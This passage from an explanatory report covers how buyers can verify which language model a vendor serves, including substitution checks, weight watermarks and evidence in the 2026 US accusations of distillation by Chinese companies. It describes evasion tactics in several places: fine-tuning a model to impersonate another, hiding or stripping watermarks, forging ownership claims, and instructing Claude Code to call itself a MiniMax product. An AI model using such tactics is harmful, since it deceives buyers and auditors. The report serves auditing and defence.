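A vendor may truthfully name the model in its contract but then serve a cheaper one through the interface. The agency can test for this more easily if it can also query a genuine copy of the contracted model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, their term for unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address through which a customer reaches one model).

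The main check used LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers looked more like those of a different model. Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up with known models. It gave a false alarm in 3% of tests of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

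LLMmap was probably less reliable at identifying which model had replaced the original. It matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet both scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small could hardly have done so well. Either the resellers were using a different substitute, or LLMmap was wrong that they had replaced GPT-5 at all.

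A service can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of US medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A reseller's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell short of the official service's. An agency should therefore test performance on its own claims as well as the model's identity.

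The audit deliberately excluded the developers' own services, established cloud platforms and resellers that disclose where their models come from, so the 45.83% figure does not show how often ordinary government suppliers substitute models.

### False accusations

Substitution checks can mistake a change of settings for a change of model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, for example with its reasoning switched off or with extra instructions, and applied six published checks, including LLMmap. Every check wrongly flagged the model as a substitute in at least one configuration, and three did so every time reasoning was off. Some of the 11 failures among the resellers could therefore be genuine models running with unusual settings.

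One of the six checks, described in *KBF* (2026), caught all 155 substitutions in its original trial and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. But when Lu and colleagues used a different approved reasoning setting, it wrongly flagged the genuine service in 67.5% of audits. The genuine endpoints in the original trial were presumably closer to the reference copy.

More testing makes false accusations more common when a service is compared only with its default settings. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the number of test tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. Settings change the model's behaviour, and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. Allowing a wider margin doesn't help, because some legitimate settings changed the behaviour more than replacing the model with a modified copy did.

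They solve this by listing the permitted settings in the vendor's claim. The tester compares the service with the genuine model under each setting and rejects the claim only if none is consistent with all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. The same idea would work in a contract. Birch would name its model and list the reasoning modes, hidden instructions and compressed versions it may use. Any other configuration would be a breach, even if the underlying model were the same.

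### When only some requests go to another model

A vendor could save money less conspicuously by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check for this that uses the weights of the model the vendor claims to run. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The method first adjusts for differences in settings, which tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising. It then counts the individual answers that still look unusual.

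The researchers tested the method on 26 honest endpoints whose exact settings they did not know, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. They also simulated vendors that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests elsewhere. The table shows how often an audit of 200 ordinary requests caught these vendors.

| Model that replaced Qwen3.8-27B | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
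|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The method easily detected when a model from another company had been substituted. It almost never detected the previous version of the same model when the developer hosted it, even when that version answered a quarter of the requests. Another host's copy of that version was much easier to detect, so hosting settings can apparently hide a substitution. An audit costs less than $0.16 in request charges. The method needs the model's weights, so an agency cannot use it on closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

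### Products built around a model

Researchers usually run these tests on a bare model, but Birch sells a claims product, and the software around the model can change or block the answers a tester needs.

Most products put a system prompt, the vendor's hidden instructions, before each request. If Birch's instructions tell the model to begin every answer with "Recommendation:", the first word is no longer evidence about Cedar. A product may also use retrieval, which looks up regulations or old cases and adds them to the request, so the model answers a different prompt from the one the agency sent.

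Filters that refuse off-topic prompts discard evidence. Suppose Birch's product refuses 90% of the agency's 1,000 sentence beginnings because they are unrelated to disability claims. If refusals never count as matches, agreement falls from 62% to 6.2% with Cedar and from 48% to 4.8% with the closest control. The z-score drops from 6.4 to 1.4, which is too low to support any conclusion. The agency could send 10,000 prompts, which would raise the z-score to about 4.3, or write prompts that look like parts of real claims.

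Some products route easy requests to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. A test that uses short sentence beginnings might then reach only the small model and provide no evidence about the model that decides difficult claims. Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are even harder to test because they may return little ordinary text. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses and reports detecting a different model in all 630 pairs it tested. But AgentProv was also one of the six checks that produced false accusations when Lu and colleagues changed the settings.

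Many interfaces do not reveal the probabilities behind each word. The agreement test doesn't need them, and a tester can estimate them for the other two methods by sending the same prompt repeatedly. For LLMPrint, this increases the time from about 14 seconds to 28 minutes on the researchers' hardware. Estimating them can also reduce accuracy. LLMPrint recognised 81% of compressed Qwen3 8B models this way, down from 96%.

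A vendor can update its model without notice, so a test result may not stay valid. Vicuna's ancestry changed between versions 1.1 and 1.5, and a vendor that hosts its own model can make such a change overnight. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests. The agency could save Birch's answers from the day it accepted the product and compare later answers with them. It could do this without knowing which model Birch uses, but it would need to know about permitted updates to avoid treating them as breaches.

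Vendors may also try to evade the tests. Nikolić and colleagues assume the vendor won't try this, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass as another.

The models that governments buy may also be much larger than the ones in these experiments. The agreement study tested models of up to 4 billion weights, the training-order study up to 12 billion and LLMPrint up to 20 billion, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion. Larger models may agree with one another more often because they predict text better, which would make it harder to tell whether agreement comes from shared descent or competence. Larger models also often give the same wrong answers. The training-order test might work better on larger models, since the larger Pythia models retained a clearer trace, but further training weakens that trace. After one OLMo model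 was trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to give a p-value below 0.0001.

An agency can avoid many of these problems if its contract includes the right to test the bare model, without Birch's instructions, retrieval or filters. It would then have to check that the live product uses the same model as the test interface. Birch could help by letting the agency turn the extra software on and off, so testers could compare the test interface with the live product under identical settings.

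## Marks embedded in the weights

Before releasing a model, a developer can train a secret mark into it, called a weight watermark, and later look for that mark in other companies' products. The developer then doesn't have to rely on traits the model happens to have. Many researchers call these marks fingerprints, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, even though developers add them deliberately.

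In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) trained a network so that a secret calculation on some of its weights would produce a message. Adi and colleagues (2018) instead trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, so a tester could find the mark by querying the model.

### Chain and Hash

Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), developed a method that uses secret questions to mark language models. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*.

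Suppose Cedar's developer wants to mark Cedar. It first writes ten questions that ordinary users are very unlikely to ask. Each can be a string of ten random tokens or a natural question about something obscure. The developer also lists 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

A hash then decides which answer goes with which question. The developer joins the question to the full set of questions and the full list of answers, and calculates the SHA-256 hash of the combined text:

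answer number = SHA-256(question, all questions, all answers) mod 256.

The result is a number from 0 to 255 that is used to pick an answer from the list. Because each hash covers the whole set, rewording one question reassigns the answers to all ten. Without this step, anyone could query Birch's model, write down ten of its more unusual answers and present them as a secret mark.

The developer then fine-tunes Cedar until it gives each assigned answer with a probability of at least 90%. Some training examples surround the question with random tokens or place it under different system prompts, so that the mark still works inside a vendor's product. Others pair ordinary questions with Cedar's original answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Marking a model took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

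Training with varied system prompts was essential, because some prompts completely hid the mark in models trained without that variety. The researchers tried seven prompts, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate and another to start every answer with "ANSWER:". In models trained with varied prompts, random questions still produced the assigned answer more than 99% of the time, and natural questions did so 83% of the time on average. If Birch told its model to begin every answer with "Recommendation:", the mark would therefore probably still show, but a separate filter that blocks strange questions would hide it.

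To show that Birch's product descends from Cedar, the developer gives the benefits agency the ten questions and the list of answers. The agency recalculates which answer belongs to each question, asks Birch's product the questions and counts the replies that begin with the right answer. Russinovich and colleagues accept the claim if at least two of the ten match.

### The chance of an accidental match

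Whatever an unrelated model replies, the hash was equally likely to assign any of the 256 answers to that question. The chance of a match is therefore at most 1/256 per question, provided that no answer on the list is the beginning of another. The chance of two or more matches in ten is at most

1 − (255/256)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/256) × (255/256)⁹ ≈ 0.00067,

or about 1 in 1,500. The real chance should be lower, because an unrelated model will usually reply with something that isn't on the list. The researchers found that unmarked models gave the assigned answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, two or more matches would occur about once in 22,000 tests.

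The agency can change the number of matches it requires. The last column of the table shows a mark that later training has weakened, so each question works only 20% of the time.

| Matches required out of 10 | Unrelated model passes (at most) | Marked model passes, 90% per question | Marked model passes, 20% per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 26 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,500 | Over 99.9% | 62% |
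| 3 | 1 in 140,000 | Over 99.9% | 32% |
| 5 | 1 in 4.4 billion | Over 99.9% | 3% |

Two matches would be enough to question Birch, but the agency should require at least five before alleging a breach of contract. If the mark is still strong, this higher threshold would almost never cause the agency to miss it.

### Persistence and model quality

The researchers tested how well the mark survives fine-tuning on two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained the plain version on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then on conversations between doctors and patients. The version that already followed instructions received only the medical training. They then calculated how many rounds of questions a tester would need for a 99% chance of getting two different right answers. The worst cases below cover tests with each of the seven system prompts and a test with no system prompt.

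| Model and further training | Random questions, worst case | Natural questions, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 2 rounds | 270 rounds |
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions, then medical | 6 rounds | 35 rounds |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, medical | 25 rounds | 2 rounds |

The mark survived in every case, but repeated questioning also gives unrelated models more chances to match. If an unrelated model gives the assigned answer once in 1,000 tries, and the tester counts any question it ever gets right, it would reach two matches about 2.4% of the time within 25 rounds and about 72% of the time within 270. A match that took 270 rounds to find would therefore be worthless as evidence. An agency should set the number of rounds in advance and ask control models the same questions the same number of times.

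These were also fairly light tests. The two datasets contain roughly 150,000 examples, whereas Llemma had hundreds of billions of tokens of further training after Llama 2. Nobody has shown that a Chain and Hash mark would survive that much training, or the extensive training that Cursor gave Kimi K2.5. Compression did much less damage. Storing each weight in 8 bits reduced the probability of the assigned answers by less than 2.5% in the worst case.

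Marking had little effect on most measures of quality. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.8% relative to the unmarked model. Mathematics scores fell more in some models, by 3.2% in Phi-3 Mini and 6.2% in the plain Llama 3 8B when the researchers used natural questions. The plain Llama model also became up to 47% better at following instructions, probably because the marking examples contained so many instructions. A buyer can test the marked model, but a developer competing on benchmark scores might be reluctant to accept even a small loss.

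### LineageMark and models with several contributors

A model may pass through several companies, as Mistral 7B did before it became RakutenAI-2.0. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that lets each company add its own mark without erasing the earlier ones. Unlike Chain and Hash, the method requires access to the weights.

Each mark is a string of 32 bits. For each bit, a company's private key selects a group of weights and gives each one a plus or minus sign. The tester adds up the signed weights,

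z = Σ*sᵢwᵢ*, where each *sᵢ* is +1 or −1,

and reads the bit as 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. To write a bit, the company adjusts the weights until the total is at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero.

Suppose Alder's key selects four weights, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with the signs +, −, − and +. The total is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the bit is 1. If Alder needs a 0, it has to lower the total by 1.1 to −0.5, so it shifts each weight by 0.275. The weights become 0.025, 0.175, 0.475 and 0.125. Real groups are much larger, so each weight moves far less.

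Later fine-tuning raises some weights and lowers others, and many of these changes cancel out in the signed total. The method also writes each bit in several parts of the model and combines the readings, counting totals far from zero more heavily.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three of Meta's OPT models, the largest with 1.3 billion weights. They marked each model, then fine-tuned all its weights three times on medical, legal or mathematical text, adding another mark after each round. All four marks remained perfectly readable throughout. With EmMark, an earlier method, older marks often fell to about half the bits correct, which is no better than guessing.

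| Change to a marked model | Bits recovered from the weakest mark, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning | 32 |
| Compression to 8 bits per weight | 32 |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 29 |
| Random pruning of 40% of the weights | 32 |
| Random pruning of 60% of the weights | 27 |

The researchers accept a mark if at least 24 bits are correct. Random guessing gets that many right about 0.35% of the time, and 1 of 200 wrong keys passed in their own trial. ELLMark, another earlier method, accepted 176 of 200 wrong keys, so almost anyone could have claimed a share in the model.

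With a 0.35% chance of a false match per key, an agency that checked a product against 100 companies' keys would have about a 30% chance of at least one false match. Requiring 29 correct bits would reduce the risk to about 1 in 780,000 per key, and the marks would still pass after 4-bit compression. A longer mark would reduce the risk further. Zhang and colleagues wrote 512 bits into a model and recovered them all, and at that length a wrong key would almost never match three-quarters of the bits.

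The evidence that marking preserves quality is less convincing. The smallest model averaged 47.5% on three standard tests before the marking and fine-tuning, and 47.3% after. But guessing would score about 42%, so the model had little ability to lose. The method remains untested on models of the size governments buy. It also shows only which companies left marks, not the order in which they worked on the model or whether a company that left no mark worked on it in between.

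### When the suspected vendor runs the system

A developer that uses Chain and Hash has to reveal its questions to prove its claim. Birch could then block those questions or train its model to answer them differently, and could pass them on to other vendors. The developer can prepare for this by embedding several sets of questions and revealing only one set per dispute.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) describes a mark designed for cases in which the suspected company controls both the model and its answers. A trusted registration authority chooses a secret key and a set of ordinary texts. The key determines an encoder, a small program that turns each text into apparent gibberish. The developer fine-tunes its model to turn the gibberish back into the original text.

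In a dispute, a judge encodes one of the texts, sends it to the suspected product and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. The reply does not have to match exactly, and an error-correcting code can repair some missing or altered words. The judge uses a different text each time, so a vendor who sees one exchange learns little about the next. The encoder is kept outside the model, so a vendor with all the weights still doesn't have it.

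Xiong and colleagues report that the mark worked every time on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, despite more than ten kinds of interference. Guessed keys never triggered it, even when they were almost correct. In the longer version of *iSeal* (2025), the mark also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca in all four models tested. Mistral 7B's score on a set of language tests fell from 64% to 55%, although the researchers describe the loss of quality as minimal. The other three models lost 1 to 3 percentage points.

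A vendor could still refuse input that doesn't look like ordinary text, or send the judge's requests to a different model, so the agency would again need access to the bare model. Someone also has to run the registry. A government could, but foreign developers might not trust it with their secrets.

### False claims of ownership

The figure of 1 in 1,500 for Chain and Hash holds only if the claimant chose the questions and answers honestly. A dishonest company could first query Birch's model, put its usual replies on the list of answers, and then keep changing the list until two of the assigned answers happened to match the model's replies. That would take about 1,500 attempts, which a laptop could make in about a second. Russinovich and colleagues call forgery computationally infeasible, but they calculated the chance of getting all ten answers right (1 in 256¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴), and their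 test requires only two.

Cedar's developer can largely close this gap by committing to the secret before release, which means publishing a hash of the complete secret with a reliable date. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, and the developer can't later substitute different ones. If the hash predates Birch's model, the developer can't have fitted the secret to that model's answers.

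A claimant can still commit in advance to a secret that many unrelated models would match. Liu, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). They slightly altered 100 pictures so that separately trained models would tend to make the same mistakes on them. They then used the pictures to claim ownership of Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service whose design and training data they did not know. Rekognition gave the required answer for 68% of the pictures, and the strictest cut-off they considered for the 2018 watermark was 59%, so a judge would have accepted the false claim. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a similar danger with traits that developers register without marking their models.

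With a language model, the same trick could be as simple as asking a question that almost any model would answer with "Absolutely". An agency can guard against this by putting the questions to several control models and rejecting the claim if they give the same answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the judge could choose the secret, as the registration authority does in iSeal. Either safeguard requires work before or during a dispute, but without one, the agency could penalise an honest vendor because of a competitor's false claim.

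### What a mark can tell a buyer

If the secret predates Birch's model, and Birch's model passes the test while the control models fail, the agency has strong evidence that Birch built on Cedar. The mark also shows the direction of descent, which the comparisons of Llama 2 and its descendants could not: Birch's model descends from Cedar, perhaps through another company's version. That conclusion holds only while the questions and answers remain secret. Once they are public, someone could train them into an unrelated model, or a developer could accidentally include them in training text from the web.

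A missing mark does not prove that Birch is unrelated to Cedar. Cedar's developer may never have added one, Birch may have started from an earlier, unmarked release, or later training may have erased the mark. Some marks can also be removed deliberately, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. A missing mark does not rule out distillation either, because distillation copies no weights, although some marks in generated text can pass to a student model.

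Only the ancestor's developer can add the mark, and only before release. An agency that later suspects Birch can't mark Cedar, because the copies already in circulation would not change. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists this among the main limits of watermarks. If Zhipu AI had marked GLM-4.5-Air before releasing it, it could have tested Solar Open as soon as Ko made his accusation. A match would have been far better evidence than Ko's cosine similarity result, but without a match Upstage would still have needed its checkpoints.

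The developer also has to cooperate. To use marks to enforce its ban on products built with DeepSeek's models, the US government would need DeepSeek to have marked the models and to share the secret, and it would have to trust what DeepSeek provided.

Most existing base models don't appear to carry a mark that a government could check. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. They found no mention of watermarks or any other technique for tracing a model's descendants. Some developers may have added marks without saying so, but an agency can't use a mark unless the developer shares the secret needed to detect it.

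## The 2026 distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, made the GLM model that Upstage's accuser thought he had found inside Solar Open. Because distillation doesn't copy weights, comparing weights could not confirm or refute the new accusation.

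### Ancestry without shared weights

Suppose Birch distils Cedar. If Cedar's answer to question *x* consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training lowers Birch's loss on that answer,

−Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where p is the probability that Birch's network gives to each token. Birch needs only Cedar's text to calculate this.

Two networks can behave identically without sharing any weights. Suppose a network called Cedar has one unit, which multiplies its input by 6, replaces negative results with zero and passes the result on. Another network, Birch, has two such units, with incoming weights of 1 and 2, and it doubles both results and adds them. For an input of 3, Cedar gives 18 and Birch gives 6 + 12 = 18. The networks also agree on every other input, but a weight test that found separate origins would be correct.

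Ancestry from distillation can pass through several companies. According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Moonshot then built Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2, and Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. If the advisory is right, Composer 2 may have inherited some behaviors from GPT-4o, a model that neither Cursor nor its customers chose.

### What the accusers made public

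The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the American developers' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. The advisory lists the American models each company used and the skills it sought. It also says the Chinese government was likely aware, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference without direct evidence.

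Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, though the dates would still be wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These problems don't refute the main charge, but an official shouldn't treat every entry as established.

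In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It linked accounts by their internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It also used data attached to the requests to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

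The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo to federal agencies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. The totals below are from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic observed each company for a different length of time, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

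| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

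Account records are good evidence of who asked what. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fixed prompt that Alibaba added to each request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, which has little use except to collect that reasoning. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but outsiders can't check this from the published account.

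Attribution has weak points too. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Laboratories also buy saved conversations from resellers, in which case the teacher model's records would lead to the reseller rather than the laboratory. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. A government could ask to inspect the logs in confidence, but an agency buying claims software would normally have to rely on what others found.

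Anthropic says Moonshot served Claude to some of its users in place of Kimi and collected the exchanges for training. It also says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude their own users' conversations, including names, email addresses and company data. These findings should worry buyers more directly, because an agency using one of these services could have sent claimants' files to a company it didn't know was involved.

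As a defence, the advisory recommends that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could also harm honest customers. SecureWorld reports that developers are meant to do this without telling the customer, and warns that legitimate high-volume users could be mistaken for distillers. An agency that sends 50,000 disability claims a week under identical instructions might well look suspicious. It should tell the developer beforehand what it plans to send, and keep checking the answers for accuracy afterwards.

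### How much distillation explains

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run Global Times that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice during talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

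The two governments disagree less about distillation than these statements suggest. The advisory calls the technique legitimate and useful, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal. The United States objects to the fake accounts and broken terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

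Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers in which researchers openly describe using American models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers are probably the best public evidence that output from American models was used to train Chinese ones, because they are first-hand accounts. But they describe open research, so they can't show what the alleged covert campaigns achieved.

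The volume of distilled data doesn't show how much it helped a model, because developers can use a small amount of good data late in training to improve particular skills. The Shanghai researchers tried to do this with 10,750 examples. Ten billion distilled tokens would be only 0.05% of the 20 trillion that Upstage planned to use for Solar Open, but Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison.

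Anthropic's countermeasures may provide an indirect test of how much Chinese models' progress depends on distillation. In October, the company reported early results in which its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If the safeguards hold, other American developers adopt similar ones, and distillation was the main cause of the progress, Chinese models should begin to fall further behind. For now, the evidence that Chinese companies queried Claude on a large scale is much better than the evidence that distillation explains most of their progress.

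### Looking for traces in the student

Without the teacher's account records, a buyer has to look for signs of distillation in the student model. A popular but weak sign is that the student gives another model's name as its own. DeepSeek V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out (Wiggers, *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, TechCrunch, 2024). But people have posted ChatGPT conversations on the public web since 2022, so a model can learn to say "I am ChatGPT" from web text without anyone distilling ChatGPT.

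Suppose 60% of distilled models sometimes give the teacher's name, and so do 30% of models trained only on web text. If the agency thought there was a 20% chance that Birch had distilled ChatGPT, hearing the name should raise its estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33.

A service that calls itself Claude might actually be running Claude, as Anthropic says happened at Moonshot. The advisory also says that MiniMax inserted instructions telling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. A vendor can set the name in one line of the system prompt, so a correct name proves nothing either.

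University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests looking for linguistic patterns that a student model shares with its teacher. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right for 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% for random guessing. This makes it plausible that a student could pick up a recognisable style from its teacher, but doesn't show how often that happens.

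Researchers at Copyleaks, which sells AI detection software, applied a similar classifier to DeepSeek-R1. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) reports that it attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI. But it attributed almost none of the texts from Microsoft's phi-4 to any model family it was trained to recognize, although Microsoft describes GPT-4 as phi-4's teacher. So the classifier can miss a distilled model. It could also wrongly flag an independent model whose web training data included a lot of ChatGPT's writing. To measure how often that happens, an agency would need control models trained on the same web data but not distilled from another model, and few modern developers can guarantee that theirs qualify.

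A more direct test is whether the student was trained on the teacher's particular answers. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this tendency. Suppose Birch's average loss, a measure of prediction error, is 1.10 on Cedar's answers, while a comparable reference model's is 1.30. On similar answers that Cedar did not write, Birch's loss is 1.50 and the reference model's is 1.52. Birch's advantage is 0.20 on Cedar's answers but only 0.02 on the others, which suggests that Birch was trained on Cedar's answers. However, those answers may have come from a public website.

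*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method for identifying which questions a student model was trained on, without needing the teacher's answers. The tester gives the student a question, has it answer with its most probable token at each step, and records the probabilities. In a comparison of 20 questions from the distillation data with 20 others, the student gave far more tokens a probability near 1 when answering the questions from its training. An agency would need a list of questions the vendor might have used and an interface that shows token probabilities. The results would not necessarily show which model's answers the student had copied.

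Chen and Du (2026) report the clearest result so far in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They trained their own control models, called "shadow models". Some learned from reasoning written by a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and others only from reference answers to the same problems. The test measures how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then compares the result with those of the shadow models to get a p-value. With suspects built on Llama-3.2-3B, it identified every distilled model at a cut-off designed to flag 2% of independent ones.

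If the agency ranks Birch's score against only the independent shadow models, it would need at least 49 to reach a p-value of 0.02, since (1 + 0)/(49 + 1) is 0.02. That is affordable with models of 3 billion weights but not with models of several hundred billion. Chen and Du's independent models also never learned from any teacher's reasoning. A real vendor might have distilled a different model or used public collections of reasoning, and either could make its product look suspicious even if the vendor never distilled the model in question. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the agency might also need the developer's help, since these companies restrict access to their models' full reasoning.

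### Marks in the teacher's text

A teacher's developer can make distillation easier to prove by marking everything the model writes. Before each token, a common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the model slightly favours green. Ordinary text is about 50% green. A student trained on the marked text may pick up a weaker preference for green.

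Suppose 51% of the tokens in Birch's output are green under Cedar's key. Over *N* tokens, the z-score is

z = (0.51 − 0.50) / √(0.25/*N*).

With 1,000 tokens, z is 0.6, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 tokens, z is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. The tester has to avoid counting repeated phrases as new evidence, and should run the same test on control models to check that they score about 50%.

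*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that these marks can survive in practice, detecting the teacher's mark in a student with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the student's training text was marked. However, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that inherited marks can be removed by rewriting the training text or by correcting the student's word choices afterwards. The second method kept most of what the student had learned. A distiller who suspects a mark can therefore probably remove it, but one who bought old conversations from a reseller may not know to try.

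Unlike a weight watermark, a mark in text can help developers that never release their weights. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through account records and did not cite any mark in the text. The altered answers that the advisory recommends could also serve as marks if a developer altered them in a secret pattern and later searched suspected student models for it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

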